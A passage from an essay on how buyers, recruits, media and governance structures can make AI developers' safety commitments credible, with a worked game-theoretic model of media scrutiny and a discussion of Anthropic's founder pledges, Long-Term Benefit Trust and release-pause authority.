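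Lawmakers could make vagueness less attractive by requiring every large developer to answer the same specific questions, such as which tests it ran on a model and how long they took. SB 53 lists subjects that a framework must cover but lets developers choose their own risk thresholds.

### Paying only for conduct that someone has checked

Buyers and recruits can make false claims less profitable without waiting for a court. In the reversed example, the insincere developer keeps its 14 even after exposure, so the chance of exposure must reach 70% to stop it from copying a promise that everyone believes. If they instead withhold the 14 from any developer that fails a check, the required chance falls to about 41%, where the developer's expected reward (14 × 0.59) roughly equals its expected loss (20 × 0.41).

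An insincere developer might respond by keeping its promise if doing so costs less than 14. The audience would then be no better at telling which developers are sincere, but it would get the tests it wanted.

Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question*, suggests that a company buying AI could use its contract to require the supplier to give notice when it materially changes a promised protection, fix the problem, and let the customer leave where possible. Some of the income that the developer now receives whether or not it keeps its word would then depend on keeping it. Recruits also have some bargaining power. A sought-after researcher could ask to see the evaluators' findings before accepting an offer, or negotiate the right to keep unvested shares after resigning over a broken commitment.

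Most buyers won't want to pay for such checks themselves, particularly when the danger falls mainly on other people. But one evaluator's public report can serve every buyer, which makes it cheaper for each to insist on good results. Governments and large companies are the most likely to start insisting on them, as large buyers did with data security audits.

### When people stop checking

Journalists can also expose careless developers, and buyers can use their reports to decide whom to trust. *Can Media Act as a Soft Regulator of Safe AI Development?* (Correia da Fonseca, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) uses a model to study whether the media could keep developers careful without help from regulators.

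Developers in the model make either safe or unsafe products. Users can adopt every product, adopt none, pay for careful reporting, or follow free reporting that is no better than a coin toss. Developers and users gradually copy the strategies that earn others more.

In one version of the model, careful reporting is right 90% of the time and costs a user 0.05. Developers earn 0.4 each time someone adopts their product, and making it safe costs them 0.1. If all users rely on careful reporting, a safe developer earns 0.9 × 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.26 and an unsafe one earns 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.04, so developers switch to safe products.

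Once every product is safe, a user who adopts everything gains 0.4, while one who pays for reports gains only 0.9 × 0.4 − 0.05 = 0.31, so users stop paying for reports and trust every developer. An unsafe developer then earns 0.4 and a safe one 0.3, so unsafe products return. A user who adopts one loses 0.8, so users start paying for careful reports again and the cycle restarts. With these numbers, users do better by trusting blindly whenever more than about 88% of developers are safe.

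Even with media scrutiny, cooperation collapses if careful reporting is too expensive or inaccurate, if safety costs developers too much, or if too many developers are careless at the start. Correia da Fonseca and colleagues tried more than a million starting mixes of strategies, and 38.6% ended with only unsafe products and nobody using them. In simulations with small populations and some random changes of strategy, users and developers could recover from this state.

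The model covers only harm to a product's own users, who soon learn they chose badly. Blind trust could last much longer when the danger is a rare catastrophe, since years without an accident would seem to justify it. Checks that continue no matter how trustworthy a developer looks would stop the cycle at its first step. This is a good argument for legally required evaluators, because voluntary demand for checks tends to fall as a developer's reputation improves.

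### The founders' pledges

Anthropic's seven co-founders have each pledged to give away 80% of their shares. The pledges were worth $112 billion at the offering price, but the company's filing describes them as "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent (Canelakes, 2026, *'Voluntary, revocable'*). The founders have not decided when or to whom they will give, and most of their shares are locked up for up to a year after the listing.

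An insincere founder could make such a pledge while giving up almost nothing. Breaking it publicly would be embarrassing, which gives founders some reason to keep it. But because the pledge has no deadline, a founder can put it off indefinitely without clearly breaking it. Anthropic has gone further by contributing 846.8 million shares, worth about $74 billion on November 23, to its Public Benefit Fund. It still owns the fund, though, and has not announced when it will distribute the money.

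Even a binding pledge would be better evidence of the founders' generosity than of their caution. If they kept the remaining 20%, they would have about $4 billion each on average. A founder who gave everything away might still want the share price to rise, because that would make the gift worth more. The founders would also keep their power under the pledge. Sataua (2026) explains in *Anthropic's founders' 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion* that a founder could give away 98% of their stake and still help decide how to cast the controlling vote.

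### Who could stop a release?

Anthropic's governance structure is a stronger commitment than the pledges because it changes who can make decisions. The founders' special share protects the company from shareholders who might demand faster releases, but it would protect careless founders just as well. Founder control is also common. *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that 15 of the 31 technology companies that went public in the US in 2025 had more than one class of shares.

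The Long-Term Benefit Trust is more unusual. It lets financially disinterested trustees choose most of the board. Founders who cared only about money would have more to fear from this than sincere founders would, so the trust fits the sorting condition. It could also keep the company to its mission after the founders leave, which would address Patell and Guest's worry about changing motives. The founders' control ends once their holding company has had fewer than three of them in it for 90 days.

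But the founders and employees may together be able to overrule the trust. Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. Its four current trustees are the head of a global health organization, the head of a national security think tank, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve and a Harvard physicist. They may be good at judging whether managers are honest, but may still have to rely on those managers, or on outside evaluators, to explain what a model can do.

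Outside shareholders can do little to enforce the arrangement. According to Sharma, an investor or group must hold at least 10% of a defined pool of votes for a year before it can sue to enforce the trust agreement, and must keep that stake throughout the case. For ordinary releases, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer have the final say on whether a risk assessment is adequate. The board and the trust must both approve if the company relies heavily on the argument that its systems add little to the risk other developers already create. This requirement applies where an outside check is most valuable, because a company in a close race would be most tempted to use that argument.

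Sharma proposes that boards specify who can pause a release, estimate what a 90-day delay would cost, and set penalties for managers who bypass the rules. Anthropic can probably afford such a delay. Mowshowitz put its cash at $131 billion before the listing, nearly eight times its third-quarter revenue, and it could keep selling its existing models. Its directors and trustees would find it hard to argue that the company couldn't survive a pause. If they overruled the chief executive and stopped a profitable release, outsiders would learn much more about the company's governance structure than they can from its written rules.
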